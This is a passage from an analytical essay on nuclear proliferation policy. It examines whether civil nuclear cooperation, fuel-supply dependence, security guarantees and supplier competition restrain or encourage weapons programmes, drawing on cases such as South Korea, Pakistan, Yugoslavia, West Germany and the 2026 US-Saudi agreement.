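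One case can change either result. Pakistan's first power reactor began operating in December 1972, eleven months after the country launched its weapons programme. If it had opened a year or two earlier, the top row would have two starts and a yearly chance of 0.34 percent, and reactors would look harmful instead of harmless. Iran is the doubtful case in the other comparison. Work on its reactor at Bushehr began in 1975 but had stopped by the time Iran started its weapons programme, during the war with Iraq. Without Iran, three starts remain and the chance falls from 0.51 percent to about 0.38 percent.

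Subtracting one pair of rows from the other isolates countries with a power reactor under construction but none operating. They account for 188 country-years and three starts, or 1.6 percent a year, which is about eight times the rate for countries with no power programme. Without Iran, the rate is still around five times as high.

The pattern fits the idea that dependence restrains countries, because a country still building its first reactor has the contracts and the training but no electricity to lose. It also fits the idea that governments that want a bomb order a reactor as cover. Three cases are too few to decide between these explanations, but either would be a reason to watch countries most closely in the years before a reactor opens.

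Countries with power programmes tend to be richer and more industrial, which by itself makes a weapon easier to build. Miller therefore ran nine regressions to estimate the link between power programmes and the pursuit of weapons while holding other differences constant. He paired each of three measures of a power programme with each of three sets of controls: time alone, wealth and industry, or politics and security.

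In seven of the nine estimates, power programmes were associated with less pursuit of nuclear weapons, and none of the nine was statistically significant. The estimate least favourable to Miller's argument came from counting reactors under construction without controlling for wealth and industry. It fell just short of significance (p = 0.09), and excluding Iran raised the p-value to 0.26. When he controlled for wealth and industry, a power programme was associated with 40 percent higher odds of pursuit, and industrial capacity with odds about seven times as high.

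Unlike Kroenig's, these estimates include any harm from reprocessing deals that follow reactor sales, so the weak link is better evidence against a harmful effect. But 15 starts are too few to rule out a moderate one. At the rate for countries without a power programme, one would expect 1.6 starts in the 780 country-years with one. If power programmes doubled the risk, one would expect 3.2. There were four, which is a little high if power programmes had no effect but unsurprising if they doubled the risk. Miller acknowledges that the tests have limited statistical power but argues that a strong harmful effect should still have produced large positive estimates.

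Power programmes did not clearly help countries finish a bomb either. Of the nine countries that had a power programme while pursuing weapons, four succeeded (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa), compared with three of the eight without one (China, Israel and North Korea). North Korea is hard to classify because an international consortium began building a power reactor there in 2002 and stopped a year later. Counting it as having a programme changes the figures to five of ten and two of seven.

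However, Miller counts 21 countries that gained a latent weapons ability by building enrichment or reprocessing facilities but did not acquire weapons, and 15 of them had power programmes. He considers this outcome imperfect but much better than 21 arsenals, and he attributes the absence of weapons partly to sanctions and intelligence.

### Reactors and agreements

Miller's result differs from Fuhrmann's partly because Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements, while Miller counted only power reactors whose construction had begun.

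Fuhrmann's data include 24 countries that signed an agreement on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) pursued nuclear weapons at some point. Fuhrmann's data count these five as countries that were promised help with nuclear power, while Miller's count them as countries that pursued a bomb without a power programme. This overlap shows how two careful studies of the same history can support different conclusions, though it does not show that the agreements came before the pursuit of weapons.

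Both findings may be right. Training and a research reactor make a bomb easier to build, but a country can lose them without losing its electricity supply. A fleet of power stations also makes a bomb easier to build, but it leaves the country vulnerable to a cut-off. Miller suggests this, noting that ending technical aid or an agreement does far less harm than crippling a power industry. If so, the riskiest offer is a small one that teaches skills without creating dependence, such as Canada's research reactor in India.

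### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan both started weapons programmes shortly before they began building nuclear power stations. Power reactors therefore did not stop either government from wanting a bomb, but the United States could put pressure on both by threatening their nuclear power programmes.

South Korea imported its oil, so the 1973 price rise made nuclear power central to its economic plans. It needed American equipment and fuel for its first power reactor and wanted to buy more reactors from the United States and Canada. It also arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France and justified the purchase as part of the power programme. After India's test in May 1974, American officials became much more suspicious of such plans.

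Washington threatened to cut off nuclear supplies to South Korea, and Canada warned that the country would get no power reactors unless it gave up the French reprocessing plant. Miller cites Daniel Drezner, who judges that a cut-off would have devastated South Korea's plans for energy independence, and Etel Solingen, who thinks the economy might have stalled without American equipment and fuel for its first nuclear power plant. Seoul cancelled the reprocessing plant in January 1976 and gave up its weapons programme later in the decade.

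Taiwan was in a similar position. It imported more than 80 percent of its energy, mostly as oil, and its new reactors ran on American fuel. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands about the nuclear programme, most said Taiwan had to accept them because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. The officials' own reasoning is unusually direct evidence for the dependence argument.

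However, both governments also relied on the United States for their defence, and Miller accepts that threats to withdraw protection and aid played a key part. Nobody can say whether the threat to nuclear supplies would have been enough on its own, and it did not stop Taiwan from making a second attempt in the 1980s.

Dependence can also change what people inside a country want. In Japan, the nuclear industry relies on foreign trade and has a strong interest in keeping the programme peaceful. After North Korea's test in 2006, Japanese industry officials opposed even discussing a weapon, because doing so might disrupt their plans for reprocessing. A nuclear establishment that depends on imported uranium has a reason to lobby against the bomb, whereas Sagan and Walsh worried that nuclear establishments would lobby for it.

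Sweden became dependent on American supply almost by accident. It had combined its civil and military nuclear programmes to save effort, which gave the United States influence over both. The heavy water for its dual-purpose reactors came from the United States, and using it for weapons would have broken the spirit of the supply agreement. Meanwhile, Washington kept enriched uranium cheap to make light-water reactors more attractive.

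The four countries that did acquire weapons alongside a power programme show where the restraint fails. The United States never threatened France, whose programme came before China's 1964 test had hardened American policy. South Africa faced sanctions but believed they would continue because of apartheid even if it gave up the bomb. India and Pakistan both faced sanctions in the late 1970s, which Washington later waived for the sake of other priorities. American intelligence mostly underestimated South Africa's programme but generally anticipated the other three, where the restraint failed because Washington was unwilling to impose lasting penalties.

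### The Emirati pledge and the Saudi exception

In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates pledged not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. American officials call this pledge the "gold standard". A country that makes it is about as dependent on suppliers as a nuclear customer can be, because it must buy fuel for as long as its reactors run.

Only two of the 26 such agreements the United States has in force, those with the UAE and Taiwan, meet the standard, according to *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026). The Emirati pledge is also conditional, because the UAE may ask to revise its terms if a neighbour obtains more permissive ones from Washington.

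That neighbour is now likely to be Saudi Arabia, whose crown prince said in 2018 that it would develop a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. In more than a decade of negotiations with the United States, the Saudis refused both the pledge and the Additional Protocol, a stronger form of IAEA inspection. The agreement of July 2026 requires neither. The Trump administration sent the text to Congress on 24 August (Arms Control Association, 2026).

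Under the agreement, American and Saudi officials will spend two years studying whether enrichment in the kingdom makes sense. If both governments then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could host enrichment up to 5 percent uranium-235. After a further study, the limit could rise to 20 percent, at which point most of the work to reach weapons grade is done. Press reports describe a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. The Arms Control Association warns that knowledge could still leak and that a Saudi government could seize the plant if relations broke down.

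The agreement could both increase and reduce American leverage over Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia agrees to work with approved suppliers for reactors, fuel and the rest of its nuclear industry, which officials have presented as a privileged role for American firms. If it comes to rely on American reactors and fuel, Washington will gain the kind of influence it had over South Korea. But a country that can enrich its own uranium has less to fear from a fuel cut-off, so enrichment in the kingdom would weaken the dependence that the commercial terms are meant to create, particularly if the plant ended up under Saudi control.

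The inspection terms matter as well, because leverage does little against a programme that nobody detects. The Additional Protocol lets inspectors visit places without nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, and seek access to undeclared sites. The Saudi substitute allows short-notice inspections, but apparently only at sites involved in cooperation with the United States. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) also points out that the substitute does not allow sampling across wide areas for undeclared material.

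Supporters reply that the gold standard was always rare and that refusing a deal would leave the market to Russia and China. They can also point out that the agreement does not oblige Washington to supply enrichment technology. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said there was no reason to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia soon, since the country does not yet have a reactor. Menton thinks the joint study may postpone the question, but finds it odd to offer a country at such an early stage a path to enrichment.

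Congress is unlikely to stop the agreement. On 1 December two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey, said they expected a vote late that week or early the next on their resolution to block it. The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) reported that the resolution would probably not win majorities in both chambers, and opponents would also need enough votes to override a veto. Democrats take control of Congress in January and could try to add conditions. President Trump has insisted that Saudi Arabia join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries recognised Israel, although the agreement's text does not require this.

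Even if the agreement takes effect, the United States will have little nuclear leverage until somebody builds the reactors. The Arms Control Association notes that supporters of the American agreement with India also promised reactor sales, but that no American company has sold India a reactor since the deal was completed in 2008.

### More than one seller

A cut-off hurts only if the customer cannot buy elsewhere. Miller cites the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe, who argues that competition among nuclear suppliers makes proliferation more likely, because sellers undercut one another's export standards to win contracts.

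An invented example shows how quickly competition among sellers can weaken the threat of a cutoff. Losing all nuclear supply would do a country 20 units of harm, and if the country sought a bomb, each seller would have a 0.8 probability of refusing to serve it.

| Sellers, each deciding separately | Chance that all refuse | Expected loss from seeking a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 12.8 |
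| 4 | 0.41 | 8.2 |

A government that values the bomb at 10 would hold back if there were one or two sellers but not if there were four, even if each seller were as strict as before. If the four followed a common rule and refused together, the expected loss would return to 16. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exists partly for this reason, and Miller reads Gheorghe's work as evidence that such institutions have limited the damage from competition.

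Events in the 1970s offer some support for that reading. Foreign suppliers planned to export enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, each time with civil power as the stated reason. In every case the United States blocked at least part of the export or got the safeguards tightened. Competition had led suppliers to offer the technology, but Washington could press both the supplier and the buyer.

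The United States has less weight in the nuclear market now. As of 2017, American vendors had won export sales for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide, and Russia had become the leading exporter. Customers who dislike the gold standard pledge can turn to Russia, which does not ask for it, and the United States then loses both the sale and the influence that comes with it. Miller therefore advised Washington to stop demanding the pledge, sell the reactors, and use diplomacy and the threat of sanctions to keep buyers from enriching. The Saudi agreement goes further than he advised, since it drops the pledge and also describes how enrichment might begin.

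Saudi Arabia's behaviour casts some doubt on how readily buyers switch suppliers. It invited bids for its first two power reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, yet kept negotiating with Washington for more than ten years and still has no power reactor. Slow planning and plentiful oil may explain part of the delay, but the Saudis evidently wanted something from the United States that the other sellers could not provide.

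A switch to Russia would not necessarily bring access to enrichment either. According to Menton, neither Russia nor China has shown much interest in passing enrichment technology to its customers. Both have commercial reasons to avoid it. Russia's state company Rosatom prefers to sell fuel for the lifetime of a reactor, and a customer with its own enrichment plant would need less of that fuel.

A country that buys a Russian reactor on those terms is still dependent, but on Moscow, and whether that restrains it depends on what Moscow wants. Miller considers Russia's record strong because it has long supplied fuel and taken the used fuel back, but he notes that it had scaled back some of its efforts against proliferation as relations with the United States worsened. Washington can still threaten a country's trade, banking and military aid, as it did to bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear agreement,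 but it had to persuade or coerce many other governments to cooperate.

Competition also gives existing customers a reason to ask for more. Menton reports that the United States has already signaled that it may allow South Korea to enrich and reprocess, fifty years after it made Seoul give up the French plant.

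## The case that motives and competence matter more than offers

When the United States pressed South Korea to give up its French reprocessing plant, it threatened to withdraw troops as well as nuclear supplies, and Cleary considers the threat to withdraw troops more important. A government that fears invasion wants security, which reactor fuel does not provide. People who think civil offers matter little start from this point. Some argue that the decision to build a bomb depends mainly on motive, others that the outcome depends on competence, meaning whether a country's scientists and managers can complete a weapon, with or without foreign help.

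### Protection as an alternative to the bomb

*The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) argues that a state acquires nuclear weapons only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity, neither of which has much to do with reactors or fuel. A state is willing if it faces a grave threat that no reliable ally will defend it against. Its opportunity depends on its relative power, since a stronger enemy may attack before the bomb is ready.

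On this account, the closest thing to a safe alternative is a security guarantee, in which a stronger state promises to defend the recipient. Like a fuel supply, a guarantee helps only to the extent that the recipient trusts it. But unlike fuel, which only meets a civil need, it addresses d, the value of the dangerous capability.

*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combines statistics on many countries with a case study of South Korea. It finds that security guarantees significantly reduce the recipients' tendency to seek nuclear weapons.

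In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), Gerzhoy doubts that reassurance is enough. A threatened country can never be sure that its protector will still be willing to fight in twenty years, so it has reason to want both the guarantee and its own bomb. According to Miller's review of Gerzhoy's work, *Article Review 50* (2016), Gerzhoy counts 27 countries under American protection during the Cold War, 12 of which explored or pursued nuclear weapons.

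That count does not contradict Bleek and Lorber. Countries seek protection because they are in danger, so many protected governments would have had a reason to want a bomb anyway. They should be compared with equally threatened countries that had no protector, and more than 12 in 27 of those might have sought a bomb.

Gerzhoy concludes that the protector must also threaten to leave. An invented example shows the difference this makes. A government values its own civil programme at 10 and an offer of fuel at 9, and building would cost it 9. A bomb is worth 12 to it without a protector and 9 with one. It values the protection at only 6 because it doubts that the protector would fight.

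| Invented offer | Worth of building | Worth of the offer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel only | 10 + 12 − 9 = 13 | 9 | Builds |
| Fuel, and protection that continues regardless | 10 + 9 − 9 = 10 | 9 | Builds |
| Fuel, and protection that ends if the country builds | 10 + 12 − 9 = 13 | 9 + 6 = 15 | Accepts |
| The same, but the country values the protection at 3 | 10 + 12 − 9 = 13 | 9 + 3 = 12 | Builds |

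In the second row, the country keeps the protection whether or not it builds a bomb, so the guarantee only makes a bomb somewhat less useful. In the third row, it would have to give up the protection to get a bomb. The last row shows why Gerzhoy expects threats to withdraw protection to work only on countries that depend heavily on their protector.

### West Germany

In 1954, as a condition of rearming and joining NATO, West Germany promised not to produce nuclear weapons on its own soil. It could still hope to obtain them from an ally or build them abroad with partners.

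The American guarantee that followed was, in Miller's judgement, perhaps the strongest in the country's history. It included a formal treaty, hundreds of thousands of troops, and American nuclear weapons on German soil to which German soldiers had physical access. West Germany was still interested in a bomb. Miller argues that Monteiro and Debs's theory has trouble explaining this, because the Soviet Union, West Germany's only serious threat, also threatened the United States, which was able to counter it.

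President Kennedy was prepared to put the guarantee at risk. He told the British that the United States would consider "hauling out" of Europe if Bonn broke its 1954 promise, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. Gerzhoy argues that a combination of such threats and renewed assurances made German leaders back down.

The assurances seem to have mattered as much as the threats. When the Johnson administration abandoned the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO nuclear force under shared control, West Germany again considered acquiring nuclear weapons. Miller therefore suspects that West Germany also wanted a share in nuclear decisions, and objects that Gerzhoy's theory does not specify how many troops or how much consultation an ally needs.

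Domestic politics also affected West Germany's decision. Finance Minister Franz Josef Strauss led the opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty because he feared that Germany would be "boxed in". West Germany signed only after the September 1969 election made Willy Brandt, who supported the treaty, chancellor. American pressure may have made a bomb unattractive to any German government, but it had not persuaded the previous one to sign. *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* (Payne, 2026) describes the question as only "seemingly settled" in 1969.

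### What Washington offered Pakistan

Pakistan lost its eastern half in the 1971 war with India. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto took power afterwards and within weeks told the country's top nuclear scientists to build a bomb in three years. He had said in 1965 that Pakistanis would eat grass, if necessary, to match an Indian bomb.

After India's test in 1974, Pakistan asked the United States for a security guarantee and for permission to buy arms. The Ford administration refused the guarantee. It lifted its arms embargo early in 1975, but few weapons followed and India's conventional lead kept growing. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) quotes Bhutto as saying in 1974 that if Pakistan had the conventional arms it needed, it would not "hazard our economic future" on a nuclear programme. Bhutto was trying to buy arms at the time and had ordered work on the bomb two years earlier, so he had reason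 to exaggerate.

In August 1976 the United States offered Pakistan 100 A-7 attack aircraft if it gave up the reprocessing plant it was buying from France. Bhutto refused and faced few consequences. Kissinger withheld the aircraft but not other military aid, and observed that Pakistan was receiving so few American arms that threatening to stop them would hardly change anything. The next year, officials proposed that President Carter offer military aid, economic aid and financing for a French reactor. Carter favoured selling only a less advanced aircraft and questioned whether the United States should help pay for the reactor.

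As a substitute, France proposed changing the reprocessing plant it was selling Pakistan to "co-processing", which yields a mixed reactor fuel that experts considered harder to use in weapons. Pakistan, which had only one power reactor and therefore little civil use for plutonium in any form, rejected the change. France cancelled the sale in 1978. American intelligence thought the cancellation sharply reduced the chance of a Pakistani bomb, but Pakistan was already working on uranium enrichment.

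The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of the country's enrichment programme, then reversed itself when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. In January 1980 Carter offered Pakistan $400 million a year in military and economic aid, which it turned down as too little. The Reagan administration soon agreed on a new package and obtained an exception to the law that had stopped the aid.

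These offers failed because none addressed the threat from India. Washington never offered a guarantee, so Pakistan's history does not show that one would have failed too. But a guarantee in 1974 would have come two years after Bhutto's order, and Pakistani leaders might not have believed it because the United States had embargoed arms to Pakistan during the 1965 war.

### The wider relationship

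Cleary concludes from his four cases that a country is most likely to give up fuel-making when its leaders consider their relationship with the United States strategically vital and believe a fuel-making plant would endanger it. South Korea met both conditions, but Pakistan's leaders did not trust the United States enough to meet the first.

West Germany, this time as a supplier, met the first condition but not the second. In 1975 it agreed to sell Brazil between two and eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Washington's close relationship with West Germany gave it a powerful threat but also made it reluctant to use that threat. Kissinger and President Ford were uneasy about the sale, but they did not raise it in three meetings with Chancellor Helmut Schmidt that year because they needed German cooperation on the economy, oil and European security. American officials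 did persuade Bonn to attach stricter safeguards.

Four cases with one clear success are thin support for a general rule. Cleary's second explanation for the failures is that American governments seldom put non-proliferation ahead of their other aims. If so, some recipients might have accepted a better offer or yielded to a firmer threat, though Cleary thinks stopping Pakistan would have been difficult in any case.

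### Scientists who left Yugoslavia

A country with a strong motive can still fail to build a bomb. A few weeks after India's test, President Tito of Yugoslavia ordered his military and scientific leaders to build a nuclear weapon. The country had received three research reactors and equipment for extracting plutonium, which Norwegian engineers had trained its staff to use. The project made almost no progress and ended in 1987.

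Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, argues that the foreign help contributed to the failure. Training abroad also gives scientists a reputation and job offers, which make it easier for them to refuse weapons work, complain or emigrate. A poorly run programme gives them reasons to do so, as does the work itself, because its secrecy stops them publishing and their foreign colleagues disapprove of it. Most studies miss this effect because they assume that a recipient gains whatever a supplier gives.

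Yugoslavia sent 440 scientists abroad for specialised training in the 1950s. Most came home, but many of the most talented stayed away. The physicist Dragoljub Jovanović urged his best students to leave, and Western scholarships gave them a way out when the government strictly controlled emigration. By 1961, six of the seven men who had led the three main nuclear institutes in their first decade had resigned, and four of them had left the country.

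Their departures led others to leave. After the founding director of the institute in Ljubljana left, his successor would not let the physicist Bogdan Povh attend foreign conferences. So in 1962 Povh went to Germany on a tourist visa, and he built a career there. Ivan Supek, who ran the Zagreb institute, stayed and campaigned against the government's nuclear plans, relying on his international fame to protect him. In 1968 a French delegation found that a fifth of the scientists formally employed at Vinča, the largest institute, were working abroad. One of the physicists who heard Tito's order in 1974 left within a month for a research post in Washington.

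The best evidence for Hymans's argument is that the programme had been doing well before the help arrived. The head of Norway's nuclear programme visited in 1952, praised the scientists and thought they lacked only money. The scientists then received large amounts of money and foreign equipment, and their programme declined.

But the programme had other problems. Vinča had a fatal reactor accident in 1958. Tito's secret police chief, who oversaw the programme, replaced the directors of all three institutes. The government halved funding in 1966, about a year after it opened the borders. Hymans himself considers bad management the main cause and does not claim that Yugoslavia would otherwise have built a bomb. He also relies partly on interviews and emails from decades later, when scientists had good reason to remember themselves as reluctant.

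Hymans accepts that civil nuclear help brought some countries closer to a bomb. India is the usual example, but it had enough scientists to survive a brain drain and managed its programme well. He thinks Yugoslavia is more typical of developing countries but says that only further case studies can settle the matter.

He also reports a statistical result that fits his argument. In some of Philipp Bleek's models, countries that received civil nuclear help were significantly less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek did not believe that the help caused this and suspected that the models left out some other factor. Alexander Montgomery found a similar pattern and was more willing to believe that help can hold a weapons programme back.

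### Help that slows a programme

Montgomery explains in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that blueprints and machines leave out tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing the work. They also depend on local conditions, such as a supply of precision parts, that the recipient may lack. A country can therefore spend years trying to copy a design that suits it badly.

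His main example is the centrifuge plans that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole from Urenco for Pakistan. Urenco had already abandoned the design. The plans were incomplete and did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. The machine's long rotor, made of several tubes joined by flexible bellows, had to pass through speeds at which it vibrated dangerously. To build Khan's centrifuge, Pakistan gave up work on a simpler, single-tube design that stays below those speeds.

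Montgomery cites R. Scott Kemp's estimate, in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), that Pakistan needed six years for its centrifuge. Countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own took an average of two. These were different kinds of machine, so the four-year gap reflects the difficulty of Khan's design and does not measure the effect of foreign help in general. Kemp's two-year average may matter more for civil offers. If a country can develop a working centrifuge that quickly by itself, neither withholding the technology nor leaking some of it through a civil offer changes the timing much.

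Brazil's experience also supports this view. According to Cleary, the enrichment process that West Germany sold it performed poorly, while a secret Brazilian programme mastered making nuclear fuel without German help.

Hands-on help might still have a large effect. Pakistan got its bomb with such help from Chinese technicians. According to Hymans, Kroenig accepts that tacit knowledge is important but sees this as one more reason to fear help with enrichment and reprocessing. An offer that brings in foreign experts for years is therefore riskier than one that delivers drawings or sealed equipment, unless the people those experts train later leave, as many Yugoslavs did.

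Khan's customers also became easier to watch because they used the same parts. American and British intelligence learned what to look for and tracked one shipment for Libya from the factory until it was intercepted in 2003. North Korea did better, choosing a superior Pakistani design and soon making the parts itself. Montgomery accepts that this has probably enlarged its stockpile. But North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not bring that test forward.

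Krige and Sarkar (2018), in *US technological collaboration for nonproliferation*, think that sanctions, American legislation and poor management in recipient countries explain only part of the nonproliferation record. Using historical evidence on Israel, Egypt, India and West Germany, they argue that the United States often gave technological help in order to slow weapons programmes. Boston University's *Sarkar Publishes Journal Article on U.S. Nonproliferation Policy* describes this use of help with reactors and space programmes as "technological diversion".

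Diversion could work for the reason Hymans gives. If a country has few good engineers, those busy with a power reactor are not working on a bomb. But evidence of what American officials intended does not show that diversion succeeded. India and Israel built nuclear weapons. Egypt and West Germany did not, but Egypt struggled to find a supplier of the most dangerous technology, and West Germany risked losing its protector.

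### Why some threats worked

American threats worked against South Korea and West Germany, even though both faced heavily armed enemies, because the United States threatened to withdraw the protection they wanted a bomb to replace. It had much less to withdraw from Pakistan. Motive therefore does not decide everything, but it determines how much a supplier must put at stake, and a fuel contract is rarely enough to sway a frightened government. Taiwan is a partial exception, because its officials cited their coming dependence on nuclear electricity as a reason to comply.

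*The Right Tool* (Petrovics 2021) summarises research showing that military intervention, threats of force and economic sanctions fail more often than not, though they may discourage other countries from starting programmes. This deterrent effect is easy to undercount because a government that expects to give in has little reason to start, so the countries that suppliers end up threatening are disproportionately the determined ones.

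West Germany may not have seen the pressure coming because, as Miller suggests, the United States had no credible reputation for punishing nuclear ambitions until the 1970s. If so, later allies may have held back without any visible threat, and a historian would probably attribute their restraint to a lack of motive.

Motive is also hard to measure separately from how a country responds to offers. It is circular to say that Pakistan refused every offer because its motive was strong, and then cite the refusals as proof of the motive. Bhutto's words in 1965 are some independent evidence of motive, since he spoke them years before any of the offers.

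### Judging competence in advance

Competence has the same problem, but worse, because a failed programme always looks incompetent afterwards. In 1964 an official American estimate listed Yugoslavia among eleven countries that could make nuclear weapons or would soon be able to. In 1978 American intelligence made the opposite mistake and underestimated Pakistan. Both estimates seem to have given too much weight to equipment, which Yugoslavia had just received and Pakistan had just lost.

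Hymans's history suggests some better signs. Foreign visitors could see that senior scientists were resigning and that many of the remaining staff worked abroad. In 1961 a French visitor to Vinča noted that the institute bought whatever equipment was newest, without a coherent plan. An analyst who put these observations together in 1968 could have predicted that the project Tito ordered in 1974 would fail. But Hymans chose these signs already knowing that it had failed. A proper test would apply them to several programmes before anyone knew the results.

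The type of government is easier to record in advance. Montgomery cites research finding that regimes built around one ruler seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than others but succeed less often, because they govern badly. This is at best an average tendency. Pakistan's programme produced a bomb even though Montgomery describes it as badly governed, with rival plutonium and enrichment teams and almost no oversight of Khan.

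Suppliers might also learn about competence by giving help and watching what the recipient does with it. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* models this mathematically. In the model, help shortens the recipient's path to a bomb but also gives suppliers a signal of how capable its scientists are, which lets them judge what other concessions to offer. Suppliers sometimes find the information worth the loss of bargaining power, although the help can still lead to a bomb. However, they have to give the help before they find out how capable the recipient is.

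## Whether the promise of supply is believed

A government that could build its own fuel plant may be content to buy fuel instead if it expects deliveries to continue. In the rule b + d − c > p × s, p is that expectation. Recipients base it partly on how the supplier has treated other customers. In 1974 the United States gave all of its customers reason to doubt that deliveries would continue.

### The closed order book

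At the start of 1974 the United States was the only country selling enrichment abroad on a large scale. It sold through the Atomic Energy Commission, a government agency whose three plants had originally served the weapons programme. Until 1973 customers could order about a year ahead. To make demand more predictable, the Commission then required them to sign eight years before the first delivery and commit for at least ten years. Anyone who wanted first deliveries between mid-1978 and mid-1982 had to sign by 30 June 1974.

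The deadline set off a rush for contracts, and the Commission stopped signing most of them on 9 June. By the end of the month it had signed contracts to fuel 273,000 megawatts of power stations and had requests for another 91,000. It could fuel only about 320,000 in total, even if it ran its plants differently.

GAO, which reviewed the episode for Congress, counted 93 waiting requests, 78 of them foreign. In August the Commission offered ordinary contracts to all 15 American customers and to 33 of the foreign ones. The other 45 got contracts that would take effect only if American regulators approved recycled plutonium as reactor fuel, which would have stretched the uranium supply enough to cover the gap. The regulators never approved it. President Nixon promised on 6 August that the United States would supply these customers in any event, but he left office three days later.

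The Commission stopped taking long-term orders and expected private American companies to meet later demand, but none had firmly committed to building a plant.

The way the Commission shared out the contracts also gave customers reason to worry that their place in the queue depended on their standing in Washington. American officials had always described access as first come, first served. On that basis Japan would have received 25 ordinary contracts and Western Europe only one of the 33 it wanted, so the Commission moved five from Japan to France, West Germany and Spain. Because Nixon had promised fuel to Egypt, Israel and Iran, the Commission also signed provisional contracts with them while everyone else waited.

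The shortage was mainly in fuel that customers had ordered but did not yet need. In a 1979 meeting recorded in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Proposed Briefing by DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979), the Energy Department's William Voigt agreed that customers could not have used the fuel as fast as they had contracted for it. The government let them postpone or cancel orders without charge in 1975, but it did not offer a new long-term contract until 1978. Voigt explained that successive administrations had wanted private companies to take over enrichment. *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (Montange, 1986) reports that official demand forecasts had been about ten times too high. By 1985 the non-communist world could enrich almost twice as much uranium as it needed.

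### What the closure caused

The governments behind Urenco signed its founding treaty in 1970, and France and its partners founded Eurodif in 1973. These dates do not support the claim by Montange, a lawyer who had advised clients in the uranium industry, that the closure forced foreign governments to develop competing plants. In March 1974, three months before the closure, the Commission's Brussels office reported that European utilities had little interest in American contracts, partly because they hoped to buy from Urenco and Eurodif. The utilities' interest returned in June, when Urenco seemed likely to be late and the oil crisis had led France to plan more reactors.

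The closure helped the European plants win customers. *U.S. Policy on Enriched Uranium*, an interagency study by the NSSM 209 Study Group for the White House, warned that the "contracting gap" was pushing foreign buyers to look elsewhere or expand their own programmes. By mid-1979 the owners of six German reactors and one Spanish reactor had cancelled American contracts worth about $1 billion. The German owners moved to Urenco and the Spanish to Eurodif.

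German utilities bought enrichment from Urenco although American enrichment cost $89 a unit and the European plants charged $20 to $30 more. Voigt admitted that the German government had pressed them to do so, but the utilities also told him they doubted they could get their fuel out of the United States. Congress had tightened the export rules in 1978, and European customers generally applied for a separate licence for each reload of fuel, so even a customer with a valid contract could not be sure of delivery. The utilities were probably paying some of the premium, which was a quarter to a third, for greater certainty of supply.

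Brazil's case is harder to judge. The 45 conditional contracts included fuel for Angra 2 and Angra 3, Brazil's planned second and third power reactors. In June 1975, less than a year later, Brazil signed a deal with West Germany for reactors and fuel-making technology, the first sale to cover the whole fuel cycle. The timing suggests that Brazil stopped trusting the United States to supply fuel and decided to make its own.

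But Brazil had wanted its own enrichment plant for years, and the United States had refused its request for the technology. Brazil was also behind its rival Argentina in nuclear technology, and its military government valued the prestige and independence of making fuel. Cleary quotes a CIA report that Brazil chose West Germany primarily because it was willing to provide an enrichment plant. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) uses archival records to trace West Germany's own reasons for the deal, which included strengthening the governing coalition and finding work for the nuclear industry.

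The closure therefore probably strengthened the case for a plant that Brazil already wanted. In the rule's terms, p fell for a country whose b and d were already high. American officials then gave Brazil further reason to doubt foreign supply. According to the Wilson Center, the Ford administration pressed Euratom's supply agency, which handles nuclear material for the European Community, to stop all transfers of special nuclear material (enriched uranium and plutonium) to Brazil.

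### Small doubts over a long life

According to the White House study, foreign dependence on American fuel was valuable because it helped to enforce safeguards. Washington used that leverage against South Korea, but customers who had done nothing wrong could see it too. An assured supply restrains a recipient only if it expects the fuel to stop if it seeks a bomb and to continue if it does not. The closure made recipients less confident that the fuel would continue if they did not seek a bomb, and no more confident that it would stop if they did.

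Even a slight doubt about supply matters, because a reactor runs for decades. The table assumes that the risk of a cut-off is the same every year.

| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Chance that supply lasts 10 years | Chance that it lasts 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 90 percent | 67 percent |
| 2 percent | 82 percent | 45 percent |
| 5 percent | 60 percent | 13 percent |

A government willing to rely on a supplier for ten years may refuse to do so for the life of its power stations. Alternative sellers reduce the problem, since a customer cut off by one can turn to another. Competition therefore makes the promise of fuel more believable, but it also weakens a supplier's threat to cut it off.

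### North Korea's two reactors

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon and eventually dismantle it. The United States promised to arrange the supply of two light-water reactors, with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, by a target date of 2003, and to provide 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. The two governments also agreed to move towards normal political and economic relations.

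The deal staggered the obligations so that neither side had to trust the other with everything at once. The freeze and the oil deliveries began immediately. North Korea had to satisfy inspectors about its past plutonium production before it received the main nuclear components, and it would finish dismantling its old reactors when the new ones were complete.

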